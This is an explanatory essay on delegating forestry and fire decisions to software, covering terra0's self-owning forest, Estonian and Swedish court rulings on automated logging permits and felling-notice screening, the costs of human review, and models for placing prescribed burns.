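The most extreme proposal for delegation comes from an art project. *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) describes terra0, a forest that would sell its own logging licences and eventually own itself.

The founders would buy some forest and sign it over to a smart contract, a program that carries out transactions automatically on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). In return, they would receive tokens representing the forest's debt to them. Every six months, another program would analyse satellite images to estimate the number, age and condition of the trees. The contract would calculate how much wood it could sell without reducing the tree population, then sell licences for that amount, and the buyers would fell the trees. The contract would use the income to buy back the founders' tokens. Once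 it had bought them all, no human would hold a stake in the forest, and the contract could start saving for more land.

In an example from Seidler and colleagues, a hectare of spruce forest costs about €10,000 and produces up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year. At €30 per cubic metre, that brings in €300 a year and repays the price in about 33 years. They acknowledge that the example leaves out the rising value of older trees. It also leaves out taxes and the costs of computing and surveys.

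Owners in debt sometimes cut too many trees, and managers can give in to pressure from a sawmill. A felling limit fixed by contract doesn't change for either reason, and anyone can read the contract's rules in advance. Trees that take 150 years to grow could benefit from this arrangement because their owner would never need money urgently.

But Seidler and colleagues limit their model to timber sales for convenience, though they recognise that a forest is also a habitat and a place for recreation. The contract's data include the age, number, type and growth rate of the trees, but not nests or streams, so it would manage the forest without taking those into account. A more advanced version would calculate which trees were most profitable and sell or grow only those, which could turn a mixed forest into a plantation. Seidler and colleagues also don't explain who would check the felling.

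Suppose the contract licenses a cut that destroys an eagle's nest. The founders have been repaid and no longer have a stake, and the buyer had a licence. A court could perhaps fine the forest, but that would take money from the place that was damaged.

The group's later work relies much more on people. Its Autonomous Forest, commissioned by the LAS Art Foundation, consists of two plots of mainly birch and alder at Reesdorf in Germany. *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a non-profit association owns the land and a council of token holders votes on what to do with it. The association must carry out the council's decisions if they are lawful and fit the project's mission. Kolling, one of the founders, says in Elysian Press' *A self-governing forest by terra0* that a long-term project needs a group of people who will stay interested and contribute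 money and time. The same essay describes New Zealand's Whanganui River, which is a legal person, but two human guardians act for it.

The change doesn't prove that full delegation is impossible, because the group also changed its aim. The original forest was supposed to trade in the market, while Autonomous Forest is meant to take land out of it.

### Values, local knowledge and unusual cases

A better model can't settle a disagreement about values. An optimisation program can show which burn sites drop off the list if an analyst gives owls twice the weight. But if nobody sets that weight openly, the analyst who fills in the number has made the decision. A legislature or a public process could set the weights first and let software apply them, but weights chosen for a whole region may look wrong when people see what they mean for a particular valley.

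Xu and colleagues describe a related problem with measurement. An AI system may score well at identifying species without improving biodiversity. Developers can reduce this problem by testing whether decisions made with the system lead to better results in practice, but they can't use accuracy figures to decide whether biodiversity should come before jobs.

Some missing local knowledge can be collected. If the records don't show that a culvert has washed out, someone can survey the road. Other knowledge may never get into a database, and sometimes it shouldn't. Xu and colleagues point out that there are good reasons to restrict data on endangered species and Indigenous knowledge. A community might reasonably refuse to map its sacred sites for a program that ranks places to log. But an official in a distant office doesn't know where those sites are either, so the lack of local knowledge is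 a reason to ask local people before the decision, whether a person or a system makes it.

Machine learning models often perform much worse in conditions that differ from their training data, so unusual cases are harder for them. Developers can build a system that refers unfamiliar cases to a person, and an Estonian court has similarly distinguished standard logging cases from unusual ones. But a system can only recognise a case as unusual from the data it has. If a landslide opened above a stand last week, the application may still look ordinary. An official might miss the landslide too, but someone who lives below the slope could phone her about it.

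The Harvard workshop concluded that AI must help expert decision-makers, not replace them. Xu and colleagues give the example of ElephantBook, which suggests matches between a new photograph of an elephant and a database of more than 50,000 images. Experts check the suggestions, which lets a small team monitor over 2,000 elephants. This division of labour suits photographs, which experts can check by eye, better than forecasts of tomorrow's fire. The workshop also based its conclusion on participants' experience and did not directly compare expert and AI error rates.

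### Mistakes that last and mistakes that spread

A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes about which trees to fell, but a felled tree can't be restored, whether software or an official made the decision. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to leave time between any decision and its effect, so that a neighbour or a biologist can object before felling starts. An agency could also limit automatic approval to small cuts.

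Wrongly pausing is usually safer than wrongly going ahead when the decision is about logging, but not when it is about prescribed burning, because fuel keeps building up during the delay. An agency that judged a system only by escaped fires would miss the harm caused by blocking burns.

Software can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. An official who misreads a rule affects only the cases she handles, but if a faulty map conversion shifts every reserve boundary by 30 metres, a program may approve logging inside every reserve in the country until somebody notices. But one correction fixes all future cases, and a good log lets the agency find the earlier ones more easily than it could trace the scattered mistakes of five officials.

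Which of these is worse depends on how quickly the agency finds the error. Suppose the imaginary permit office inspects 200 randomly chosen sites from its 15,000 automated approvals each year, and an inspection always reveals any fault present. If a fault affects 1 percent of approvals, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If it affects 0.1 percent, the chance drops to about 18 percent, even though 15 sites a year are wrongly approved. Because random checks are likely to miss rare faults, the office needs a targeted search for any that would be disastrous.

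### Who can answer for the decision

People often object that a decision about someone else's land needs a person who can answer for it. This can mean two different things.

Accountability may mean that someone must explain the decision and face the consequences. Automation doesn't rule that out, because in Bovens's definition the accountable actor can be an organisation. An agency can therefore answer for the rules it gave a program and the data it used. This is easiest with fixed rules and hardest with a black box, though better explanation methods might help. But the agency must accept the responsibility and can't refer complaints to the vendor.

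Alternatively, it may mean that the people affected are owed the attention of somebody who could have decided otherwise. Making the system more accurate can't meet that demand. A family that might lose its house to an escaped burn can reasonably want a person to have thought about that house before lighting the fire. An official who approves a file in a few seconds hasn't given it that attention either.

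The second demand is most convincing where the decision-maker has a real choice. Few landowners need a person to consider whether a stand has reached the minimum felling age, as long as they can dispute the record.

### Tests for a particular decision

An agency can apply these arguments to one decision at a time, starting with how much discretion the decision involves. It can test this by asking whether two competent officials who agreed on all the facts could lawfully reach different answers. If they could, the decision requires judgement, and a program that makes it applies a judgement someone else made earlier.

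The agency should then list every fact the law makes relevant and find out where each is recorded, how old the record is and how often it is wrong. If the law protects nesting birds and the last survey was six years ago, the data don't cover what the law requires, and training a better model on the same data won't fix that.

It also needs to know whether anyone could stop or repair the harm, and who would suffer it. An owner who asks for quick automatic approval may accept some risk to her own timber, but her downstream neighbour hasn't agreed to any risk to his water supply.

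Finally, the agency should ask who would notice an error. Owners complain about wrongful refusals but have little reason to complain about wrongful approvals, and removing the tree may destroy the only evidence of the mistake. An agency that counts complaints could therefore conclude that its system is too strict when it is too lenient.

Here is how three decisions might fare:

| Test | Is the stand old enough to fell? | Would the cut disturb a nearby nest? | Should the crew light the burn today? |
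|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | None, if the law sets a fixed age | High | Some, within the burn plan |
| Data | Good if the register is recent | Often old or incomplete | Good for weather, poor for crew fatigue |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not after felling | Not if the birds abandon the nest | Not after an escape |
| Who bears it? | Wildlife, and the owner if refused | Wildlife and the public | Crew, neighbours and wildlife |
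| Are errors visible? | With site checks | Rarely | Escapes are, but missed chances aren't |
| Reasonable role for software | Decide, with site checks | Inform an official | Block a burn outside the limits, but never light one |

High discretion or missing data is enough to keep a person on the decision, even if the system has an excellent record, so an agency shouldn't add these answers into a score. The other answers help the agency decide how much checking it needs and how long to wait before acting. The agency can also divide a single case, so that software checks the stand's age while an official considers the nest.

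### When human review is worth its cost

For decisions that pass these tests, the agency still has to decide whether human review is worth paying for. In an example with invented figures, a system makes the wrong decision in 1 percent of felling cases. Having an official review every case, at €80 per review, lowers the error rate to 0.5 percent.

For 10,000 cases, the agency would spend €800,000 on review, or €80 per case, to reduce errors from 100 to 50. Review therefore prevents 0.005 errors per case, and it pays for itself if the average error costs more than €16,000 (€80 ÷ 0.005).

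The agency could prevent more errors per euro by reviewing only the riskier cases. Suppose it can identify a tenth of the cases in which the system is wrong 6 percent of the time, and that review still halves the errors. Review then prevents 0.03 errors per case and breaks even if an error costs about €2,700. In the other nine-tenths, the system is wrong about 0.44 percent of the time, and an error would have to cost about €36,000 for review to break even.

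The average cost of an error can also hide which errors do the most damage. Suppose that of the 50 errors review prevents, 45 are wrongful refusals that cost the owner €2,000 each, and 5 are wrongful approvals that cause €200,000 of damage each. The average is €21,800, which is enough to justify reviewing every decision. But over 90 percent of the benefit comes from preventing the five wrongful approvals, so the agency should concentrate its reviewers on approvals.

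The calculation also assumes that the official can catch the system's errors. This may not hold if the 0.5 percent figure came from a trial in which officials had fresh field surveys, but in daily work they use the same old nest map as the system. If that map causes 0.8 of the system's 1 percentage point of error, review can prevent at most the other 0.2 points, and the break-even cost rises to at least €40,000. A new nest survey may then be a better use of the money than having a second person read the old map. Automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to trust the system too much, would raise the break-even cost further.

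Some losses have no market price. The value of the timber is a poor measure of what a 150-year-old stand is worth to the beetles living in its dead trunks, or to people who have walked there since childhood. The agency can leave these losses out, which treats them as worth nothing, or choose a figure that others will dispute. The formula can at least make the judgement visible. With these error rates, an agency that skips review because it costs too much is assuming that an average mistake does less than €16,000 of harm, and it should be willing to defend that assumption publicly.

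The sum also gives 50 mistakes spread across a country the same weight as 50 in one valley, which might wipe out a local bird population. And it leaves out who bears the losses. The agency saves the €80, while a neighbour may lose a well or a house. If the agency counts only its own costs, it will review too little. Even if it counts everyone's losses, the neighbour can fairly object that a saving for taxpayers doesn't compensate her unless somebody pays her.

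## Automated logging permits in Estonia and automated screening in Sweden

Estonia and Sweden each handle tens of thousands of logging notices a year, and in both countries software has processed many of them without an official reading the file. Both systems apply fixed rules to maps and registers, and neither uses machine learning. In Estonia the software issued the permit, while in Sweden it selects which notices an official should examine. Swedish owners whose notices are not selected can generally start felling after six weeks. Conservation groups challenged both systems in court, and the two countries' top judges disagreed about whether the software had made a decision.

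### How software registered the Päraküla notices

The Estonian Environmental Board issued tens of thousands of logging permits a year using a program that applies rules people wrote in advance. The program could issue a permit within seconds of receiving a notice. *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* calls it an "expert system". Pilving, who wrote the paper, is a judge on the Estonian Supreme Court, which ruled on the system in 2023.

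The case began in May 2021, when the Board registered ten notices to fell trees on 8.5 hectares around Päraküla, a village in Pärnu County. The notices included clear-cutting 4.4 of those hectares, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*. ERR News' report on the judgment, *Estonia's top court*, mentions only four permits, all for clear-cutting, so the other six notices probably covered lighter felling.

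The land lay in a core area of Estonia's green network, a system of natural and semi-natural areas, joined by corridors, that planners mark out to preserve ecosystems and offset the effects of building and industry. A local association, Päraküla selts, asked the courts to annul the registrations. It argued that 20 endangered bird species lived in the area and that felling threatened the network. It also complained that the Board had given no reasons, so nobody could tell whether it had considered the wildlife.

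The municipality's plan set no specific conditions on felling in this core area. A program that checks only for recorded prohibitions will treat such land like any other and register the notice. But the law still required the Board to check that felling would leave the network working and connected. Because the plan set no conditions, the Board had broad discretion and had to weigh the effects of each cut itself, which nobody had programmed the system to do.

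The Board mistakenly treated the lack of a rule as permission. Better data would not have prevented this, because the map correctly showed the green network and the plan contained no felling ban.

Tallinn Administrative Court dismissed the association's two complaints in November and December 2021, and the circuit court upheld the dismissals. The Supreme Court combined the complaints and ruled for the association on 28 September 2023, in case 3-21-979. It also ordered the Board to pay €19,000 towards the association's costs.

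### What the Supreme Court required

The court treated a permit issued by software as an administrative act, so the ordinary rules for official decisions apply to it. ERR News reports that the authority running the system is responsible for the lawfulness of the system's decisions. The authority must keep the underlying data accurate, complete and up to date, and make sure the system meets every legal requirement. If the available technology can't meet those requirements, a person must take part in the decision. Dutch judges had already faced related questions about software used for nitrogen permits.

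The Board therefore couldn't blame the municipality's thin plan, and presumably couldn't have blamed a software supplier either. In Bovens's terms, the court still treated the Board as the actor that must explain the decision, even though no one there had made it in the usual sense.

The judgment still allows automated permits. In Pilving's summary, software may make standard decisions, even ones that involve discretion, but an official must decide complex or unusual cases. This allows more automation than reserving all discretion for people would. For example, the Board could decide in advance that thinning a young stand far from any protected site has no significant effect, and have the program apply that conclusion to every such case. The Board would then have to defend the general conclusion instead of each individual result.

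A program can detect an unusual case only from the data it has. That data is enough to detect a cut in the green network, because the program can compare the boundary of the cut with a map and send any overlap to an official.

The court acknowledged that the Board's practice across the country differed from what the ruling now required, but said this was no reason to stop registering notices throughout the green network. It said a general halt would restrict owners too much, since protecting the network doesn't require a complete ban on logging or even on clear-cutting.

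The association lost its argument that the Board should have assessed how the felling would affect the climate. The court said that one cut obviously couldn't stop Estonia from meeting its climate targets, and that the Board had no guidelines for estimating the combined effect of many cuts or dividing a quota among applicants. That is sensible for a single cut of 8.5 hectares, but it leaves nobody to consider harm that builds up over thousands of permits. A central register could add up such effects more easily than an official working through one file at a time, if a legislature or ministry first set the limit.

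### Objecting before the permit or after it

When software issues a permit within seconds, neighbours have no time to object. The Supreme Court found that the Board had also acted unlawfully by not telling the public about the Päraküla notices before it registered them. The court suggested showing each notice in the online register and allowing a week or ten days for comments.

Estonia's parliament then changed the Forest Act so that, since 1 July 2024, an owner must wait ten days after receiving a permit before felling. The Board and the Ministry of Climate considered this enough to satisfy the duty to involve the public, according to *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal* (Vaarmari and Palts, 2024), a review of court cases on logging permits. Vaarmari and Palts work for Estonia's Environmental Law Centre. An association that campaigns against logging commissioned the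 review and had brought one of the cases, but the review quotes the judgments at length.

The Supreme Court had rejected the ministry's view before the new rule took effect. In case 3-21-2074, decided on 10 June 2024, it said that the law requires an authority to involve affected people before making a decision, and that a waiting period afterwards only helps them challenge the decision.

Before registration, someone who knows about an unrecorded nest can tell the Board, which must consider what she says and, if her objection carries weight, give reasons for rejecting it. After registration, she has to challenge an existing permit and may need a court to stop the felling. The ten days also end well before the 30-day limit for going to court, so an owner can lawfully fell the trees while an association can still bring a case, unless a court orders a pause.

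Estonian courts let environmental associations challenge logging permits on conservation grounds, but individuals can't sue to protect the public interest, and municipalities have only limited rights to bring a challenge. A wrongful permit may never reach a judge if no association takes an interest in the forest it covers.

The claimant in case 3-21-2074 had a private interest in the forest, which stood between their property and a planned quarry. They feared losing a buffer against noise and dust. The Supreme Court agreed that the Board should have heard the claimant first. But it left the permit in place, because noise would stay below the legal limit without the trees and the hearing couldn't have changed the outcome. It added that owners have no general duty to keep trees for a neighbour's benefit.

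In the same judgment, the court said that the Forest Act doesn't give the Board a blanket exemption from explaining permits, and that administrative expense doesn't justify withholding reasons, since explaining any decision takes some resources. It added that people need the reasons to use their right to go to court. An automated system therefore still needs somebody to read the objections, because a program can attach a standard explanation to a standard permit but can't answer a neighbour's specific point about a particular stand unless its designers foresaw it.

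### Estonian practice since the judgment

Lower courts ruled differently after Päraküla. In November 2022, an administrative court dismissed a challenge to logging in the green network at Palojärve, partly because the plans contained no specific ban. The Tallinn circuit court overturned that decision in February 2024, relying mainly on the Supreme Court's reasoning. It held that the Board couldn't register the notices without investigating and weighing the circumstances, because the plans said only in general terms that the network should function.

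The notices expired during the case, and the courts let the association ask for a declaration that the notices had been unlawful. Such a declaration can at least change how the Board treats later notices.

The new approach still allows some felling in the network. In November 2024 the same circuit court rejected an association's challenge to sanitary felling, which removes dead or diseased trees, because it found the amount too small to endanger the environment.

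Two court cases about eagles show what an official can add to a permit decision. In one, the Board refused to allow felling in the habitat of a white-tailed eagle even though the rules to protect the site were still in draft. Tallinn Administrative Court upheld the refusal in December 2023, relying on the general duty to avoid environmental danger. In the other, the Board allowed a clear-cut where lesser spotted eagles lived but limited when it could take place, and the court upheld those limits in June 2024. The Nature Conservation Act already prohibits disturbing nesting birds, so the limits repeated an existing duty, but an owner is more likely to notice that duty when the permit gives dates.

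People at the Board have also overlooked information they already had. The National Audit Office's *Follow-up activities of the audit "Forest Felling in Protected Areas"* (2025) examined logging permits in forest that the state had chosen to make up for damage from Rail Baltic, a new railway. The line would destroy habitat of the capercaillie, a large woodland grouse, and both the Environmental Board and the State Forest Management Centre (RMK), which manages state forest, had helped choose the replacement areas. RMK applied to log there anyway, arguing that the restrictions weren't yet official, and the Board approved the permits.

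RMK felled 282 hectares before the logging stopped, including 62 hectares within the planned replacement areas. Of those 62 hectares, 17 were the best substitute for the lost habitat. No equivalent forest remained nearby, so the state had to replace those 17 hectares by protecting 443 hectares of other forest, 26 times the area. The change delayed the regional plan for the railway by almost seven months.

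The auditors blamed the way the Board organised its work, not a programming error. But their account also shows that any system that relies on a register can miss areas not yet entered in it. The white-tailed eagle's habitat was in the state's nature database, EELIS, so the Board found it when checking the notice. The planned capercaillie areas weren't yet in the database. Other staff at the Board knew about them, but that knowledge played no part in the approval of the permits.

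The Board described its current procedure in its reply to the auditors. It checks whether any conservation restriction applies to the land and, if so, sends the application to a specialist. The specialist consults the rules for the site and the guidelines for the species. For land in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected sites, the specialist makes a discretionary decision or a preliminary assessment of the effects. If the records are old or incomplete, staff can do more fieldwork.

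This has a person review many of the cases where judgement matters, as Päraküla requires. But the database still determines which cases reach that person. The auditors responded that the Board must also use important information that nobody has entered yet. The Ministry of Climate proposed a law that would let an authority suspend a permit application for up to 28 months while the state decides whether to protect a compensation site, but only if the site is in EELIS. The quickest improvement may be to enter proposed sites at once. The minister said this would happen until the law changed.

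### Sweden's map check

In Sweden, an automated system selects which felling notices go to an official. The Swedish Forest Agency described the system in a letter to the government (Skogsstyrelsen, 2023). Since March 2021, every felling notice has gone through a digital analysis. The owner or company giving notice draws the planned cut on a map. The program compares that area with geographical data, such as the slope and wetness of the ground, and with survey results and species records. It then either selects the notice for an official or lets it pass.

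The agency introduced the analysis to spend less time on routine notices and more on the riskiest ones. At the end of 2023 the program was selecting about half of all notices, more than the staff could examine. The agency had planned to improve this first version over time. It wrote that its lack of staff had forced it to concentrate on selecting fewer cases, while trying not to disregard too many of the less certain sightings of protected species.

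An agency can set an automated screen according to how much risk it will accept or how many cases its staff can handle. If it sets the screen by staff capacity, a budget cut will let more logging notices pass, even though the forests are no safer to log.

The agency has far too few staff to examine every felling notice. Its inspection plan, *Samlad tillsynsplan 2026* (Ryd, Wretenberg and colleagues, 2026), expects more than 60,000 notices a year and estimates that an official needs an average of eight hours to examine each one. At one working day per notice, examining them all would take more than 60,000 working days. The agency's three regions plan to spend about 14,400 days on inspecting individual sites in 2026. Even if staff spent all that time on felling notices, they could examine fewer than a quarter of them, and they also have to deal with permit applications, complaints and cases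 that courts send back.

Without the software, officials would still check only a quarter of the notices, and they would have to choose them in some other way, perhaps by taking whichever arrived first or sounded worst. The general arguments for automation apply strongly here, but they don't show that this screen uses the right criteria.

### The Växjö ruling

The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation challenged those criteria in court. In late 2023 it appealed against the agency's handling of 40 notices from Sveaskog, the state-owned forest company. According to Sveaskog, the society chose these sites because no official had examined the notices, not because anyone had seen protected species there.

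For each notice, Sveaskog received an automatic email confirming receipt and giving the earliest date it could start felling. The program also produced a report marked "No" for manual handling, which the agency did not share. The society argued that these steps amounted to a decision to do nothing. Courts had already disagreed about this. A court in Vänersborg dismissed seven of the appeals, while the land and environment court in Växjö took on the other 33.

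The Växjö court ruled in one of them on 15 February 2024. Its judgment is attached to the later ruling by the Land and Environment Court of Appeal (Mark- och miljööverdomstolen), *Dom M 2950-24* (2024). Swedish law allows an authority to make a decision automatically. The Växjö judges held that the program's report and the email together set out what Sveaskog could do and when, and that this was a decision the society could appeal. They criticized the paperwork because the company never saw the report, and the report alone didn't specify when felling could begin.

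The Forest Agency had helped the society on this point. When it passed the case to the court, it said that its implied choice not to act was an appealable decision and that the analysis report explained why nobody had looked further.

On the substance, the court found the species criteria too coarse. Earlier rulings on the three-toed woodpecker, the eagle owl and bats had required the agency to investigate whenever it couldn't rule out unlawful harm. The program ignored sightings that would have triggered such an investigation because it set stricter conditions on location accuracy and signs of breeding. It also didn't appear to distinguish between groups of species or give extra weight to birds on the national red list of threatened species or in the strictest category under EU law.

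The society went much further, claiming that the criteria disregarded more than 99 percent of the available information on eight protected bird species that depend on long-standing forest. The court did not adopt this figure. Even if it is correct, the share of bird sites that the screen missed could be much smaller, because many records may describe the same birds or birds that were only passing through.

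The court was harsher about water. Swedish law prohibits activities that unlawfully worsen the condition of a lake or stream, or that threaten the quality standard set for it. The program didn't check for either. It didn't use the water authorities' data on each lake and stream, and there were no general rules on logging near water that would have made individual checks unnecessary. The judges concluded that the agency "generally and knowingly" failed to apply the law.

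The court couldn't say whether this logging would do any harm, because nobody had investigated, so it cancelled the decision, sent the case back to the agency and banned the felling in the meantime. Sveaskog had objected that it had checked the sites itself and planned the logging with care for nature. The court accepted that companies must obey the rules on species and water without being told to, but said the agency still had a duty to supervise them.

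### Why the appeal court reversed it

The Forest Agency appealed and changed its position, denying that any decision had existed when the society complained. It argued that the report showed only the result of an analysis and that the agency could still step in until the six weeks were over.

The Land and Environment Court of Appeal agreed on 2 October 2024. The society had appealed before the six weeks had passed, when Sveaskog wasn't allowed to fell anything and the agency could still impose conditions or a ban. The screening and the email therefore didn't determine what the company could do, either separately or together. The case system marked notices that passed the screen as "handled", but the judges said this label made no legal difference. They overturned the Växjö ruling, dismissed the society's appeal, and allowed no further appeal.

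The judges never ruled on the screening criteria, because there was no decision to review. The Växjö court's findings on species and water no longer have legal force, but no higher court has contradicted them.

The appeal court's reasoning fits the law's timetable better than the agency's daily routine. The agency could act on any notice for six weeks, but the society said that a notice which passed the screen got no further attention unless somebody sent in information or asked for an inspection. The agency had told the Växjö court much the same. If nobody did so, the software's result on the first day determined the outcome six weeks later, so the legal right to intervene protects a forest only if someone at the agency has a reason to review the notice.

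Timing also explains much of the difference between Sweden and Estonia. The Päraküla registration was a permit as soon as the software issued it, so the Estonian judges had an obvious decision to examine. In Sweden, the software clears the notice, and the law allows the felling later.

### What can be appealed after six weeks

A Swedish felling notice counts as decided once the six weeks end, whether or not anyone at the agency has looked at it, because it is also a notice for consultation under the Environmental Code. Ryd and colleagues write that people can appeal all of these outcomes to a land and environment court. If the agency made no active decision, the court usually sends the case back because nobody has assessed it under the Code.

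An association can therefore obtain what the society wanted in Växjö, but only for one notice at a time. It first has something to appeal when the six weeks are up, which is also when the owner may start felling. Unless a court stops the logging very quickly, the association may win a new investigation only after the trees have been cut.

Sending information during the six weeks may work better. The Växjö judges said that if someone reports a protected species, the agency must take a clear position on whether to act. Under the agency's 2026 plan, staff must deal with every outside comment and request for inspection, with an average of four hours allowed for each. Neighbours and birdwatchers can therefore bring a case to staff even if the automated screening did not flag it, though only in forests that people watch.

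Appeals also take staff time from other cases. A case that a court sends back takes about 12 hours, compared with eight for an ordinary notice, and the agency must give it priority. In 2023 the agency complained that staff were spending time on such cases instead of the ones it considered most dangerous. That complaint is fair if the agency ranks risk accurately. But if the screen omits water and many bird records, the agency will misjudge the risk in those cases, and outsiders' appeals may be identifying risks that the screen misses.

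Outsiders also can't find out how many notices the agency intends to examine. The 2026 plan sets a minimum for each region, to stop appeals and complaints from taking up all the staff's time, but the agency keeps the appendix with these numbers secret. This may be justified, because a company that knew where checks were rare could take advantage. The agency could still publish the results afterwards.

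### The Swedish rules are changing

In July 2026 the Swedish government announced that it had made it easier to start felling before the waiting period ends (Regeringen, 2026). Owners no longer need special reasons to do this, as the Finnish farming newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus explains in *Metsänomistajien taakka kevenee Ruotsissa*. The change could let them remove storm-damaged trees sooner or take machines in while the ground is frozen. Rural affairs minister Peter Kullgren said that owners should be able to start once the agency has handled a notice and found that it needs no further action.

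Much depends on whether a notice that passes the automated screen counts as handled. The agency's computer system has used that word for notices that passed without an official seeing them. If passing were enough to allow an early start, the software would in effect issue permits, as Estonia's did. Neighbours would also have less time, or none, to report a nest before felling. But the change might make the agency easier to hold to account in one respect. The appeal court found that the agency had made no decision in Sveaskog's case, partly because it hadn't allowed felling to start early. By that reasoning, permission to start early would probably be a decision that an association could appeal straight away.

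A larger reform would cut back the appeals themselves. In March 2026 the government sent a draft bill, Regeringen's *Ett tydligt regelverk för aktivt skogsbruk* (2026), to the Council on Legislation, which examines proposed laws. Under the draft, a felling notice would no longer automatically count as a notice for consultation under the Environmental Code. Owners would have to consult only about the kinds of forestry work listed in a government ordinance.

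For a notice outside the list, the agency's silence would then probably no longer count as an appealable decision. The Forestry Act requires a decision only where the agency wants to influence the cut. If the screen wrongly passed such a notice, an association would have no decision to appeal, even after the six weeks. The duty to protect species would remain, but fulfilling it would depend largely on the owner knowing which species were there.

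The draft would also let the agency give landowners confidential records of protected species if they needed them to work out whether to consult. The agency could still order an owner to investigate a site, but the cost could not exceed 3 percent of the value of the affected part of the property. Appeals against the agency's decisions under the Forestry Act would go to the land and environment courts, so that two kinds of court would no longer review the same conduct. The time limit for associations to appeal would run from the day of the decision, which would favour those that follow the register closely.

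The government wants most of the changes to apply from 1 January 2027, but would set the starting date for the new consultation rule separately. It was already preparing for that rule in August 2026, when it announced that the Forest Agency would draft the list of forestry work that requires consultation (Regeringen, 2026). The formal order, *Uppdrag till Skogsstyrelsen att ta fram förslag till förordningsbestämmelser om samråd* (Regeringen, 2026), also requires the agency to issue guidance. These preparations don't establish that parliament has passed the bill, so anyone planning an appeal for 2027 would need to check.

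The list will matter as much as the screening criteria did. The agency will have to consider water, which its program left out, if the list covers every cut near a stream. But if it names only a few rare habitats, most notices will still go without that check, because of the law rather than the software.

### What a low error rate can hide

Neither Swedish court measured how many protected sites the screen missed. An agency could do so, but the figure it would most naturally publish is also the most misleading. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 notices, and 300 of the sites contain protected habitat. Its screen flags 1,500 notices for an official, including those for 210 of the 300 protected sites.

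| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected habitat | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| No protected habitat | 1,290 | 8,410 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The screen missed 30 percent of the protected sites (90 ÷ 300), a figure a biologist would care about. The agency could still truthfully report that only 1.1 percent of the notices it passed were errors (90 ÷ 8,500).

The error rate is low mainly because protected sites, like escaped burns, are rare. If the agency scrapped the screen and passed all 10,000 notices, it would be wrong about only 3 percent of them. The screen reduces this to 1.1 percent, which is useful but much less impressive than 98.9 percent accuracy sounds.

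Officials may also not examine all the notices the screen flags, as happened in Sweden. If they had time for only 900 of the 1,500 flagged notices and picked them at random, they would expect to see 126 of the 210 protected sites the screen had flagged. No official would examine the other 84 or the 90 that the screen missed, a total of 174 out of 300 protected sites, but the screen's own figures would stay the same.

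The agency can't use its flagged cases alone to calculate the share of sites it misses. The missed sites are all among the notices that nobody examined, so it has to inspect some of those too. If it picked 400 of the 8,500 at random and the inspectors recognised every protected habitat, they would find about four missed sites.

Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the audit finds exactly four, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate among passed notices runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent, or 23 to 216 missed sites. Since the screen caught 210, it could be missing anywhere from a tenth to half of all protected sites. There is also about a one-in-five chance that the audit would find two or fewer, which a manager might take as proof that the screen works well.

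A larger random sample would narrow the range, but a targeted one would find more of the missed sites. Suppose 1,700 of the passed notices narrowly avoided a flag, for example because someone had recorded an owl slightly outside the distance limit, and that these contain 60 of the 90 missed sites. Inspecting 400 of them would find about 14 of those sites. The agency would still need some random checks, because it can target only the weaknesses it already suspects. For example, if its program ignored water, no notice would narrowly avoid a flag for water.

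Inspectors also need better information than the program had. If they only check the same species records, they will miss any nest missing from those records and report that the program was right. Somebody has to visit the site in the right season, before the felling.

If the audit shows that the screen misses too many protected sites, the agency can relax the criteria so that the screen flags more notices. Suppose that raising the number of flagged notices from 1,500 to 3,000 raises the number of sites caught from 210 to 255, out of 300. At the Swedish estimate of eight hours per notice, officials would spend 57 hours per site on the first 1,500 notices. The second 1,500 would take another 12,000 hours and yield only 45 more sites, or 267 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the public values the sites, and on whether officials could find them in less time with a better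 map of nests and streams.

The audit also takes staff time. At eight hours each, 400 checks take 3,200 hours. In that time, staff could instead examine 400 flagged notices, which would contain about 56 protected sites, while the audit is expected to find four. An agency with a backlog will find it hard to choose the audit, but if it only ever examines flagged notices, it can't learn that the other 90 sites exist.

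## Prescribed burns, from choosing the site to lighting the fire

People authorise burns on US federal land, whereas in Estonia a software register issued logging permits. They have to sign the burn plan, the ignition authorisation and the checklist on the day, but they rely on models for much of what they sign, from the choice of site to the number of firefighters on the line. Qualified people signed every form for the New Mexico burn that became the Hermits Peak Fire in April 2022, but the calculations behind those forms understated the danger.

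### How a model ranks places to burn

A placement model estimates how much wildfire damage a burn would prevent. It combines a map of the fuel, the chance that a wildfire will reach the site, the value of what the wildfire would damage, and the burn's effect on later flames. The chance usually comes from a program that simulates thousands of wildfires spreading across the fuel map in different weather and records how often each place burns and how high the flames are there.

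At unit A, an invented site, wildfires threaten homes and a water supply worth $8 million, and the chance of one is 2 percent a year. Half of the simulated wildfires have low flames and destroy 10 percent of the value, while the other half have high flames and destroy 60 percent. The average loss is therefore 35 percent, or $2.8 million. If a prescribed burn removes enough fuel to keep all the flames low, the average loss drops to $800,000. The burn then saves $2 million per wildfire, or an average of $40,000 a year and $400,000 over ten years.

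In general, the avoided loss is Σqₜ(Lₜ − Mₜ), where qₜ is the chance of a wildfire in year t, Lₜ is the average loss from it without the burn and Mₜ is the average loss with the burn. Fuel grows back, so Mₜ rises towards Lₜ, and an ecologist can estimate how quickly. Both losses depend on how someone values the homes and the water supply.

Ranking sites one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two neighbouring units would together form a fuel break across a valley. If a crew burns only one, a wildfire goes round it, so each unit looks worthless by itself and the ranking leaves out both. An optimisation model can compare combinations of sites instead. It can't simulate them all, since 30 sites give over a billion combinations.

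*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) applies machine learning and optimisation to a related problem, fighting fires that have already started. It cites a 2024 model by Nguyen and colleagues for prioritising treatments within a network of fuel breaks. There doesn't seem to be a study from 2025 or 2026 that checks a placement model's choices against later wildfires. Such a check would be slow, because if each treated site had a 2 percent chance of wildfire a year, only about 18 of every 100 would meet one within ten years. Nobody could observe what the same wildfire would have done without the burn, either.

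### A ranking that turns on rare escapes

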